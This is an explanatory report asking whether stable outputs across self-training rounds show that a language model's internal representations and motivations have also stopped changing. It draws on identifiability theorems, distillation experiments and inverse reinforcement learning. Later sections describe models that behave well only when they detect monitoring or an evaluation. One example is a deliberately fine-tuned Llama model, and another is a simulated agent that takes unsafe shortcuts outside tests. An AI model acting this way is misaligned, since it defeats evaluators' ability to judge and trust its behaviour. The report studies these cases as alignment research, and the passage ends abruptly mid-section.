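# Whether a fixed point in a model's outputs fixes its internal motivations

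## What a fixed point in a model's outputs is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers train these programs on large collections of writing, and a growing share of that writing comes from other language models. Sometimes each model learns from text written by its predecessor, then writes the text used to train its successor. After enough rounds, another round may no longer change the outputs. The model has then reached a fixed point in its outputs.

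Outputs are most of what developers can easily check. A stable record of good conduct is evidence about untested situations if a model's goals settle whenever its outputs do. It is much weaker evidence if the model's goals can keep changing while its outputs stay stable, or if the outputs never determined its goals.

### Weights, representations and outputs

A language model is a neural network, a chain of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each unit in one layer acts on the units in the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to some target. After training, the weights are the same for every input, but the activity in the layers varies with the input. The pattern of activity an input produces is its internal representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde,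 Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes a network as one function per layer, each applied to the result of the one before. The representation at a given layer is the result of the calculation up to that point.

A model's output distribution gives the probability of every possible output for every possible input. Nobody can inspect all of it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^470 different inputs that are 100 pieces long.

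A model's output probabilities contain more information than its final answer, and distillation makes use of this. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a network that classifies a photograph as a dog. It may give "dog" a probability of 0.9, "wolf" 0.06, "fox" 0.02 and "cat" 0.0001. The label is just "dog", but the probabilities also show that this dog looks more like a wolf than a cat, since "wolf" is 600 times as probable as "cat". In distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run than the teacher, but the two can also be the same size, or be successive versions of one model.

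A common training target for the student is a low KL divergence, a measure of how far its distribution q is from the teacher's distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The sum runs over all outputs x. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and because p(x) multiplies each term, the teacher's likely outputs contribute most. A student trained on the teacher's sampled text, without the probabilities, in effect has the same objective, because making the samples as probable as possible also minimizes this divergence, given enough samples. Neither objective includes a term for the student's weights or representations, so if these come to resemble the teacher's, the resemblance is a side effect of matching the outputs.

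### One round of the loop

A self-training loop is distillation in which the teacher is the previous generation of the same model. One round goes like this:

1. Take the current model, generation t, with its weights and its output distribution.
2. Give it prompts and record what it writes.
3. Keep all of this text, or filter it.
4. Choose the weights from which the next generation will start.
5. Train on the recorded text for a set number of steps. The result is generation t+1, which becomes the teacher in the next round.

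Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran loops of this kind on several small open models. They first gave a model a pronounced trait, such as superstitious optimism, by training it on a few examples. Then they asked it for advice on work, health and personal dilemmas, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. They asked that copy the same sort of questions, trained another fresh copy on its answers, and so on.

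In an idealized loop, a model trains on all the text it generates and has unlimited samples from its output distribution p. The distribution that minimizes the divergence from p is p itself, so a model that continues training from its own weights already has the best possible score. Every model is therefore a fixed point of this loop. Real loops move partly because their samples are finite. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works this out exactly for n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. In the simplest case, where the model uses only each word's frequency, a word's expected frequency in the next generation equals its present frequency. But a word with frequency f is missing from a batch of M words with probability (1 − f)^M. For a one-in-a-thousand word and a batch of a thousand, this probability is about 37 percent, and if the batch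 replaces the whole corpus, a missing word never returns.

An output fixed point is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. In practice, "the outputs have stopped changing" means that they change no more than sampling noise would explain, so slow drift can go undetected.

### Three things that can stand still

A model is at a weight fixed point when another round of training leaves all its weights unchanged, and at an output fixed point when another round leaves its output distribution unchanged. The weakest condition is that the model's measured behavior has stopped changing, meaning it responds as before on the finite set of inputs that someone has tested. This is the only one of the three that anyone observes directly in a large model's outputs.

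If the procedure is fixed, each of these implies the next. The same weights give the same probabilities for every input, including the tested ones. The procedure has to be fixed because a tester who adds a hidden instruction or replaces the grader can get a different score from an unchanged model. The procedure also includes the random choices made in training. *Break Step* (2026), for instance, uses the same training seed, the number from which a computer derives those choices, for every generation in its loops.

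Neither implication holds in reverse. Measured behavior can stay the same while a model's outputs change. Klabunde and colleagues warn that close agreement between two networks on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unusual inputs tend to bring out differences. Summary scores leave out even more. Roe and colleagues trained a model into a mystical, effusive tone that they call "bliss", and in some runs its average bliss score held roughly steady for 20 rounds. To produce that score, another language model graded answers to a set list of questions on a scale of 1 to 100. Such an average can stay level while individual answers change, and it doesn't cover questions outside the list.

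The step from outputs back to weights fails for a different reason. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, if a unit passes on the sum of its inputs, doubling all the weights into it and halving all the weights out of it leaves every output of the network unchanged. The unit's activity doubles, however, so the representation changes along with the weights. A change of weights that has no effect on the outputs is called a flat direction.

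*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) treats a round of retraining, on a mixture of real and generated data, as a map from old weights to new ones. Several settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, so the map needs a tie-breaking rule. The researchers choose the setting closest to the current weights, because most training methods search locally. With that rule and unlimited data, the weights that best fit the real data are a weight fixed point, and retraining stays near them if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. For the first model, the researchers break ties by choosing the smallest weights. If they had used that rule in every round, a model's weights could have changed in the next round while its outputs stayed the same. In their setup, then, the weights stay fixed partly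 because of the tie-breaking rule and partly because of the data.

### Where each generation starts, and what it learns from

Loops differ in their starting weights, and this decides how much an output fixed point can say about the weights.

- Some loops continue from the current weights, a strategy that *AdaSTaR* (2025) calls "accumulating". Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, build their loop this way. Changes that never show in the outputs can carry over from round to round and add up.
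- Others go back to an earlier base model every time, which *AdaSTaR* calls "resetting". The main loops of Roe and colleagues do this, and so do nearly all of those in *Break Step*. Only the text passes from one generation to the next.
- A third kind starts each generation from new random weights. In the basic procedure of *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018), each student has the same architecture as its teacher but a different random seed.

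In a resetting loop, fixed outputs nearly imply fixed weights. Once the outputs stop changing, each new generation gets the same starting weights and the same distribution of training text as the one before. If the random choices are also repeated, it must end at the same weights. If each generation instead starts from fresh random weights, the weights differ every time, even when the outputs do not change. Accumulating loops are the hard case, because the outputs alone are not enough to determine whether the weights have stopped changing.

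What a fixed point means also depends on the training text. The simplest loops train on unfiltered samples of the model's output, while filtered loops keep only some of the samples. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model writes short programs, a checker runs them, and only programs that pass go into the next round of training. Ignoring noise, a loop like this reaches a fixed point when, for each task, either all of the model's attempts pass or none do, because the filter then has nothing left to select. The model can therefore be at a fixed point and still fail many of its tasks.

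In the remaining kind, the teacher is the same model with something extra in its input, such as an instruction, and the student learns to give the same answers without it. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) traces this method to Askell and colleagues (2021), who called it "context distillation". The loop moves the model toward answers it would not otherwise have given, and reaches a fixed point when the instruction no longer changes the model's answers. This can happen because the model has absorbed the instruction or because it has stopped responding to it. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) guards against the second possibility by treating the instructed answers as a fixed target within each update, so that training cannot close the gap by moving the teacher's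 answers toward the student's.

### What counts as a motivation

This report uses "motivation" to mean whatever inside a model explains why it favors some outcomes over others across many situations. The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover an explicit goal somewhere in the network, a collection of habits, or just the network's overall tendency to respond as it does. Researchers disagree about which of these, if any, language models have. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose behavior observers can usually explain by a few basic drives, such as getting food or escaping danger. There is no agreed list of such drives for language models.

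Two people might keep every promise they make, one from loyalty and the other from fear of being caught. Someone who knows only their record can't tell them apart, and in daily life may never need to. But if each makes a promise to a dying friend with no witness, the loyal one will keep it, while the fearful one will have no reason to.

The same worry applies to language models. The essay *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* compares a model that helps because it prioritizes the user's benefit with one that complies when there are signs of monitoring. The two may behave alike on nearly all ordinary inputs. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that identical behavior throughout training can lead to very different results in deployment, depending on what drove the behavior.

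These cases show that measured behavior does not settle motivation. They show less about the full output distribution, which covers every possible input, including the one that describes the deathbed promise and the missing witness. If the two people would act alike even there, the fearful one also keeps the secret promise, perhaps because she can never quite believe that nobody will find out. Most people would probably say that the two still differ, since their reasons differ. Someone who thinks that having a motive just is being disposed to act in certain ways would say that no difference remains.

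Researchers who apply the word "motivation" to AI systems differ on this. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a standard definition, the process that initiates, guides and maintains goal-oriented behavior, and studies it only through what models report and do. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe a motivation as a pattern of computation that favors the actions it "believes" will lead to some result. They add that this is only a way of modeling inputs and outputs, and they don't claim that anything inside the system is structured like a motive or a belief.

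Asking whether a model's internals have stopped changing therefore raises two questions, whether the representations are the same and whether the motivations are, and the answers can differ. In the example of the doubled and halved weights, the representation changed, but no one would suppose that the model's motivations did. For this reason, Klabunde and colleagues count two representations as equivalent if some permitted transformation, such as reordering the units or rotating the whole pattern, turns one into the other. Researchers disagree about which transformations to permit. A high similarity score also need not mean that the motivations are the same. A score taken over thousands of units could stay high while the few that matter for a rare decision change, and no one knows in advance which units those would be.

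### Three answers

One view is that two networks that give the same output on every input must have nearly the same internals, including their motivations. Another is that a fixed point in the outputs fixes only the outputs, because different motives can produce the same behavior. A third is that motivations are just dispositions to behave, so a true fixed point in a model's outputs fixes its motivations by definition, regardless of its weights.

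The disagreement is partly about facts, including how far a student's internals depend on its starting weights, whether a real network's representations can keep changing while its outputs stay fixed, and what repeated self-training has done to models. Direct evidence on the last question is thin because, as Gupte and colleagues point out, earlier studies of such loops mostly tracked the quality and variety of outputs and left the representations largely unexamined. If something inside can change unseen, developers also need to know whether any tool would detect it. For those who equate motivations with dispositions, these findings bear on the narrower problem of how much of the output distribution the tests have missed.

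## The view that equal outputs force equal internal representations

Two models with equal outputs can have different weights, as the doubled and halved weights showed. Someone who thinks that outputs determine internals therefore has to make the weaker claim that two models with the same outputs have the same representations, apart from inconsequential differences such as scale. This has been proved for one layer of a language model.

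### The linear identifiability theorem

The last step of most language models has the same simple form. The layers before it turn the input text x into a list of m numbers, f(x), which is the model's last-layer representation. The model also stores a list of m numbers, g(y), for each token y, a token being one of the word pieces in its vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, f(x)·g(y), is the token's logit, and a formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

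p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that in models of this form the outputs nearly determine f. Take two models with the same vocabulary and the same m, and suppose that they give every token the same probability after every input. Then, if a condition called diversity holds, a single matrix A turns the second model's representation of any input into the first model's:

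f(x) = A f′(x) for every x

A matrix can stretch, rotate and skew the space of representations. This one is invertible, so another matrix can undo it and no information is lost. The two models can differ in the number and design of the layers before the last.

The proof uses the odds between two tokens. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

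log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The log-odds therefore measure f(x) along the direction in which the two tokens' vectors differ. Two models with equal outputs have equal log-odds for every pair of tokens, even if these directions differ between the models. A single measurement leaves most of f(x) undetermined, but m measurements in independent directions determine it completely. Each model's f(x) is then a fixed matrix times the same list of m measurements, so a fixed matrix also converts one model's f(x) into the other's. Similarly, if one surveyor records points in meters east and north and another records them in feet along two slanting roads, one rule converts the first surveyor's numbers into the second's for every point.

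The diversity condition requires the differences g(y) − g(y₀) to span all m dimensions, which takes at least m + 1 tokens. The representations of different inputs must span them too. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has about 50,000 tokens and an m of 768. With that many tokens, vectors that start out random will almost always span every dimension. An image classifier with ten classes and a representation of 500 numbers has too few classes to meet the condition.

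Researchers often use linear probes to look for concepts in a model. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. If a probe works on one of the two models, a probe with converted weights works equally well on the other. Lengths and angles can differ between the models, so two inputs that lie close together in one may lie further apart in the other.

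In a self-training loop at an exact output fixed point, the last layer can therefore change from one generation to the next only by such a linear recoding, even if each generation starts from new random weights.

Roeder and colleagues also compared trained networks. They measured similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one representation is a linear transformation of the other and 0 when the two are uncorrelated. In a small simulation with 18 classes, two networks that started from different random weights converged to the same representation, up to a linear transformation, after about 4,000 training steps. The researchers then ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2. Across the models, the last layers were much more strongly correlated than the three earlier layers the researchers examined. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't really test it,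 because the four models do not have equal outputs.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a related conclusion about agents, systems that choose actions to achieve goals. A world model, in their sense, is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. They assume only that the agent is competent, meaning that for any goal made up of at most n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From this they prove that the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, determines an approximately correct world model.

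The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability p each time a robot pushes it. An experimenter tells the robot to push the door many times and to achieve one of two results: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot must commit to a result with its first move, turning left for the first and right for the second. A competent robot commits to whichever result is more likely, so it turns right when k is very small and left when k is very large. The value of k at which it switches is close to the expected number of openings. The experimenter can therefore estimate p from the robot's turns alone, by dividing that value of k by the number of pushes.

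The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound is about 0.07 for a door that opens half the time and an agent that is optimal at goals up to 101 sub-goals deep. It shrinks as the goals get longer, even for an agent that often fails. Richens and colleagues tried a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The procedure recovered the environment with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

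The original proof also assumes an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. Language models usually pick their outputs at random, from the probabilities they compute. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the new proof requires δ to be below one half, and the guarantee is somewhat weaker. Cifuentes also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

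In one respect this supports the view better than the linear identifiability theorem does, because it doesn't require equal outputs. If two agents are both competent, the world models recovered from them are both close to the truth, and therefore to each other, even where the agents act differently. But the agents must be competent at long goals. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at goals concerning only the next state while its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

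The result shows that the policy encodes a world model, but it also leaves open whether the agent uses one to plan. The procedure recovers the environment's actual probabilities, within the error bound, rather than the agent's own picture of its environment, which might be wrong in places.

### When outputs are close but not equal

Two generations of a trained model will practically never have exactly equal outputs, so the linear identifiability theorem is of little use unless a similar result holds for nearly equal outputs. Whether one does depends on how closeness is measured, and none holds for KL divergence. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* by constructing pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence but dissimilar representations.

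Their construction is easiest to picture when representations have only two numbers:

1. Draw the vector g(y) of each token as an arrow from the center of a circle. All the arrows have the same length and point in different directions. Place the representation of each input so that it points most nearly along the arrow of its likeliest token.
2. Make a second model by shuffling the arrows among the tokens. Move each input's representation along with its likeliest token, keeping the same angle to the arrow.
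3. Lengthen all the arrows in both models, and leave the representations where they are.

After the shuffle, the most likely token for each input stays the same, but its neighbors on the circle change, and so do the next most likely tokens. As the arrows get longer, the most likely token takes nearly all the probability in both models, so the remaining differences between their outputs add very little to the KL divergence. For a suitable shuffle, no linear map turns one arrangement of representations into the other. In a numerical example, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

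None of this contradicts the theorem, because the two models' outputs never become exactly equal, and the proof uses the log-odds of all tokens, however unlikely. Log-odds can differ greatly even when the KL divergence is small. For the photograph of a dog in the previous section, the teacher gave "cat" a probability of 0.0001. If a student lowers this to 0.0000001 and gives the difference to "dog", the KL divergence rises by only about 0.0006, but the log-odds between "dog" and "cat" change by 6.9, more than twice the teacher's gap between "dog" and "wolf".

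Similar shuffling happens in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained networks with two-number representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class formed a cluster, but the order of the clusters varied between runs. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and their representations had a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. However, their outputs were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this pair doesn't show that shuffling occurs between models with nearly identical outputs. Two numbers is also unusually few for representing ten classes. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks tended to have more similar representations than narrow ones, which gives some reason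 to expect less shuffling in large models.

### Measuring closeness by logits

Since the theorem depends on log-odds, one way to rescue it is to measure closeness in logits. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, did this. They first shift each model's logits so that they average zero for every input, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The squared logit distance d² is then the sum of the squared differences between the two models' logits, averaged over inputs. They proved that

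mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the direction, among the m it uses, in which they vary least. A small logit distance thus guarantees similar last layers, unless the logits barely vary in some direction.

This would help with ordinary distillation if a small KL divergence guaranteed a small logit distance. In general it doesn't. Suppose that one model gives some token a probability τ and another gives it τ². As τ shrinks, the KL divergence goes to zero while the gap between the logarithms grows without limit. To rule this out, the 2026 paper assumes that neither model ever gives any token a probability below some floor τ. The bound is then

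d² ≤ [4(log τ)² / τ] × KL

The bound is weak because the factor in brackets is so large. Probabilities add up to 1, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the floor can be at most 1/50,000. The logarithm of that is about −10.8, which makes the factor 4 × 117 × 50,000, or about 23 million. Guaranteeing a squared logit distance of at most 1 would then require a KL divergence below 0.00000005. Even this assumes the most favorable case, in which the model gives every token the same probability and so has no predictive value. With a more realistic floor of one in a billion, the factor is about 1.7 trillion. A better proof is unlikely to help much, because the paper shows that for a close relative of KL divergence the dependence on 1/τ is unavoidable, apart from logarithmic terms.

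Self-training loops have this problem because sampled text leaves out rare tokens. The text contains almost no information about whether a token's probability of following some input should be one in a billion or one in a trillion. Training on the full probabilities would supply that information, but KL divergence gives it almost no weight. The theorem applies only if these tiny probabilities match too.

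A student that continues from its teacher's weights begins with the teacher's rare-token probabilities, and may keep them because training puts little pressure on them. Starting weights also matter in subliminal learning, where a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it.

### What distillation preserves

To test whether the gap between the two measures matters in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers as teachers and distilled each into three kinds of student. The first kind minimized the KL divergence from the teacher, the second the absolute differences in logits, and the third the squared differences. The data were artificial points in seven classes, CIFAR-100 photographs in a hundred classes, and computer-generated pictures of birds in 33 classes. Each bird picture also had one of 33 attributes, such as a crest color. They trained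 the bird teachers so that the attributes could be read linearly from the last layer, then fitted linear probes for the attributes to the students. The results are averages over five teachers with five students each.

| | Teacher | KL student | Absolute-logit student | Squared-logit student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points: class accuracy | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Artificial points: similarity to teacher | – | 0.580 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
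| CIFAR-100: class accuracy | 0.540 | 0.480 | 0.492 | 0.493 |
| CIFAR-100: similarity to teacher | – | 0.515 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| Birds: class accuracy | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Birds: similarity to teacher | – | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Birds: attribute accuracy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

On the artificial points, the KL students were exactly as accurate as their teachers, but their last layers were quite different. On the bird pictures, the KL students named the birds slightly more accurately than the teachers did, yet a probe read the attributes from their last layers with an accuracy of only 0.06, compared with about 0.03 for guessing. The probe's accuracy was about 0.75 for the logit-matched students.

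The theory may explain the missing attributes. If the diversity condition holds for a bird teacher, its last-layer representation of a picture is a recoding of its log-odds among the 33 classes, so anything a linear probe can read about the crest must be present in those log-odds, including the ones between species to which the teacher assigns very low probability. KL training gives these almost no weight, while logit matching copies them along with any noise they contain, which is a drawback if the teacher's log-odds for unlikely species are meaningless.

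The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the KL measure. On the artificial points and the birds, the logit-matched students also ended up closer to their teachers in KL divergence, so some of the gap may reflect how easily each objective trains. The experiment does establish that a student can match its teacher's accuracy and still lose nearly everything a linear probe could recover about some concept.

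These experiments were also single rounds of distillation between image classifiers, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. They note that other researchers have found linearly similar representations in networks trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimizing KL divergence. Something besides the training objective, possibly the early phase of training, may push networks toward similar representations.

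### Earlier layers

The theorem covers only the last layer, working backward from the outputs through a single step that is linear in f(x). The step before that is usually nonlinear, and many different earlier representations can lead to the same f(x). Even a purely linear network with several layers can produce the same outputs from a continuous range of weights. The 2025 paper by Nielsen and colleagues describes identifying earlier layers as an open problem.

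*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two networks whose earlier layers differ completely. The networks are small enough to inspect in full. Each takes a pixel's position and its distance from the center, and returns a color. Running a network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its output for every possible input. Each unit inside the network also has a picture, which shows how active the unit is at every pixel.

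One of the networks outputs an image of a skull. This network comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. The researchers rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then built a second network with the same layer structure and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, until it output the same image.

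The bred network has left-right symmetry from its early layers through to the output, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetric only at the output, after twelve layers of irregular patches. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's pattern a "fractured entangled representation", because it splits one piece of information over several places and mixes together information that should be separate.

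A defender of the first view might reply that the two networks represent the same things in different coordinates, as the linear identifiability theorem allows. To test this, the researchers replotted the units' activity along its main directions of variation. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The trained network remained disorganized in both tests.

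Changing a single weight in the bred network can widen the skull's mouth or make it wink while leaving it recognizably a skull, whereas changing any weight in the trained network produces meaningless distortion. Two models with the same outputs but different internal representations may therefore develop quite differently when trained on something new.

The skull networks return three color values, whereas a language model returns tens of thousands of probabilities, so the theorem doesn't cover even the skull networks' last hidden layer. The two networks also came from very different processes, and neither learned from an earlier version of itself. The example shows that networks with differently organized internals can produce identical outputs on every input, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a self-training loop.

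For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer only indirect evidence. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the sum wrong in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for the two sums. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but as the skull example shows, correct answers would not prove that the mechanisms had merged.

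### From representations to motivations

The view that outputs fix internals is right about the last layer when the outputs are exactly equal, and approximately right when the logits are close enough, including those of unlikely tokens. If a model reached an exact output fixed point, its last layer would keep the same linearly readable information from one generation to the next.

But the proof of the theorem also shows that, under the diversity condition, the last-layer representation of an input contains only the information already in the model's next-token probabilities for that input. The representation, f(x), is a fixed matrix times a list of log-odds computed from those probabilities, so it stops changing when they do.

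The last layer is therefore a poor place to look for a motive that behavior does not already reveal. Suppose the two models described earlier have the same next-token probabilities on every input, though one helps for the user's benefit and the other complies because of signs of monitoring. Their last layers then also agree, up to a linear recoding. Any internal difference that corresponds to their different reasons is in the earlier layers, where the theorem does not apply.

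Knowing an agent's world model doesn't identify its motivations either. In the procedure of Richens and colleagues, the experimenter supplies the goal, observes the agent's policy, and recovers the world model from it. Agents with opposite goals can need exactly the same knowledge. For example, someone who wants to lose at chess without being noticed has to understand the game as well as someone who wants to win.

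## The view that behavior leaves motivations undetermined

Some researchers argue that a model's behavior doesn't determine its motivations, so a model whose outputs have stopped changing could have any of several motivations, or could switch between them unnoticed. They give three reasons: many goals fit the same behavior, testers see only a sample of behavior, and good behavior can be a means to some other end.

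### Many goals fit the same behavior

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to earn more. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every situation, that the program is maximizing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy the best possible one. A great many do, even if the program acts perfectly and the observer knows its entire policy. One is always the function that assigns zero to every situation, because every policy then earns the same total.

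Ng and Russell added rules to choose among the candidates. They picked the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also favored functions that are zero in all but a few states. These rules produce a convenient answer, but the agent's actual goal may not be the one that is easiest to write down.

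Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change which outcomes the agent prefers. Observing the agent in other environments removes more of the ambiguity. A robot that always takes the shortest route to its charging station may value being charged or being in that corner of the room, and moving the station would show which.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that this kind of observation can be enough, provided the agent picks actions at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value to it. The log-odds between two actions then measure how much more the agent values one than the other, much as the log-odds between tokens measure a last-layer representation. In a single environment, the observer can't separate the reward for an action from the value of what the agent expects to follow. But an observer who sees the agent pursue the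 same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience, can separate them and recover the reward function up to a constant. Language models also pick tokens with exponential probabilities, but these come largely from which words tend to follow which in the training text, so treating them as a measure of what the model values would require a further argument.

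These methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's reasoning, including its mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. One such planner returns π for every reward function. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any goal.

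A chess player who wants to win and always finds the best move will make the same moves in every possible game as a player who wants to lose but is always exactly wrong about how to do it. If R is the reward for winning, the first player maximizes R. The second tries to maximize −R but chooses the moves that minimize it, which is the same as maximizing R.

### Whether simplicity settles the matter

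The second player seems far-fetched, and one would normally prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that writes it out, and reason as follows:

1. Any pair that explains the policy can also generate it, with one extra instruction to apply p to R. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than its simplest explanation.
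2. A few more instructions turn the policy into an absurd explanation, such as an agent that cares about nothing and follows the policy anyway, or one whose only goal is to do whatever the policy prescribes. These are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible pair (p, R) becomes its reverse, (−p, −R), by the addition of two minus signs, where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative.

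They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify how much of each offer was a mistake, but the absurd explanations just described don't, because in them nobody makes mistakes.

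This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The sensible explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behavior. If people pursue goals with flawed reasoning, the shortest program that reproduces their behavior may also contain those goals and that reasoning. The absurd explanations all contain the policy, so they would then have to contain the sensible explanation too.

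That reply doesn't rule out the reversed pair. A defender of simplicity can argue that even small differences in length matter, because under the usual conversion of length to probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, and ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and an explanation that is a few bits shorter in one language can be a few bits longer in another that is just as reasonable.

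Another reply is that the argument proves too much, since one could also add a pair of canceling minus signs to the laws of physics, and physicists don't worry about that. Armstrong answers it in the essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. Two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable, but anyone who wants to give the agent what it wants has to know whether that is R or −R. The two chess players would also respond differently to lessons. If a teacher corrected the second player's judgment but not her goal, she would start to lose.

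Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable behavior, and that observation alone can't supply them. People largely share such assumptions, so they often agree about one another's motives. With a neural network, researchers can also examine the weights and the training history, a kind of evidence the proof doesn't cover.

The result shows that outputs don't identify a goal, but not that self-training would ever move a model from one goal to another with the same outputs. To turn the first chess player into the second, training would have to reverse both the goal and the judgment, and a player with only one reversed would choose losing moves.

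### Testers see only a sample

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100,000. In a test of 10,000 prompts, the expected number of harmful answers is 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1, and the chance of seeing none at all is about 90 percent. To exclude that rate with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs so many clean samples that a model with the flaw would pass at most 5 percent of the time:

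(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires n to be about 300,000. If the model then answers 10 million similar prompts a day, a flaw of that size will produce about 100 harmful answers daily.

Detecting a change in such a rate takes even more samples. Suppose the rate doubles from one generation of a self-training loop to the next, from 1 to 2 in 100,000. With 1.2 million samples from each generation, the expected counts are 12 and 24. The difference is about twice its standard deviation, barely enough to distinguish it from chance. With only a few thousand samples from each, the behavior would almost certainly not appear in either generation.

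This arithmetic assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of the prompts that users will send. If something about a test shows that it is a test, the model can behave differently outside it, and more samples of the same kind won't help. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a theorem with three assumptions:

- Testers observe the model in only a finite set of interactions.
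- The possible models include some whose behavior depends on clues that a test is under way.
- Two of the possible models have different aims, behave identically throughout the test, and behave differently elsewhere.

It follows that the test can't distinguish the two models. The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the argument depends on whether such pairs exist. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to build a model of this kind from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. It complied when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, and behaved differently when the same purpose was only implied. Because the training was deliberate, the result shows that such models are possible but doesn't show that they arise by accident.

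A second illustration uses a simulated grid in which an agent has to avoid lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in actual use. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails to steer and fails without them. A third tries to save steps and takes a dangerous shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. All three are designed to cross safely in the test, so their results are the same even though the second has a gap in its skills and the third has a different goal.

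Santos-Grueiro also gives a limit on how far behavior in tests and in use can diverge:

V ≤ √(2I)

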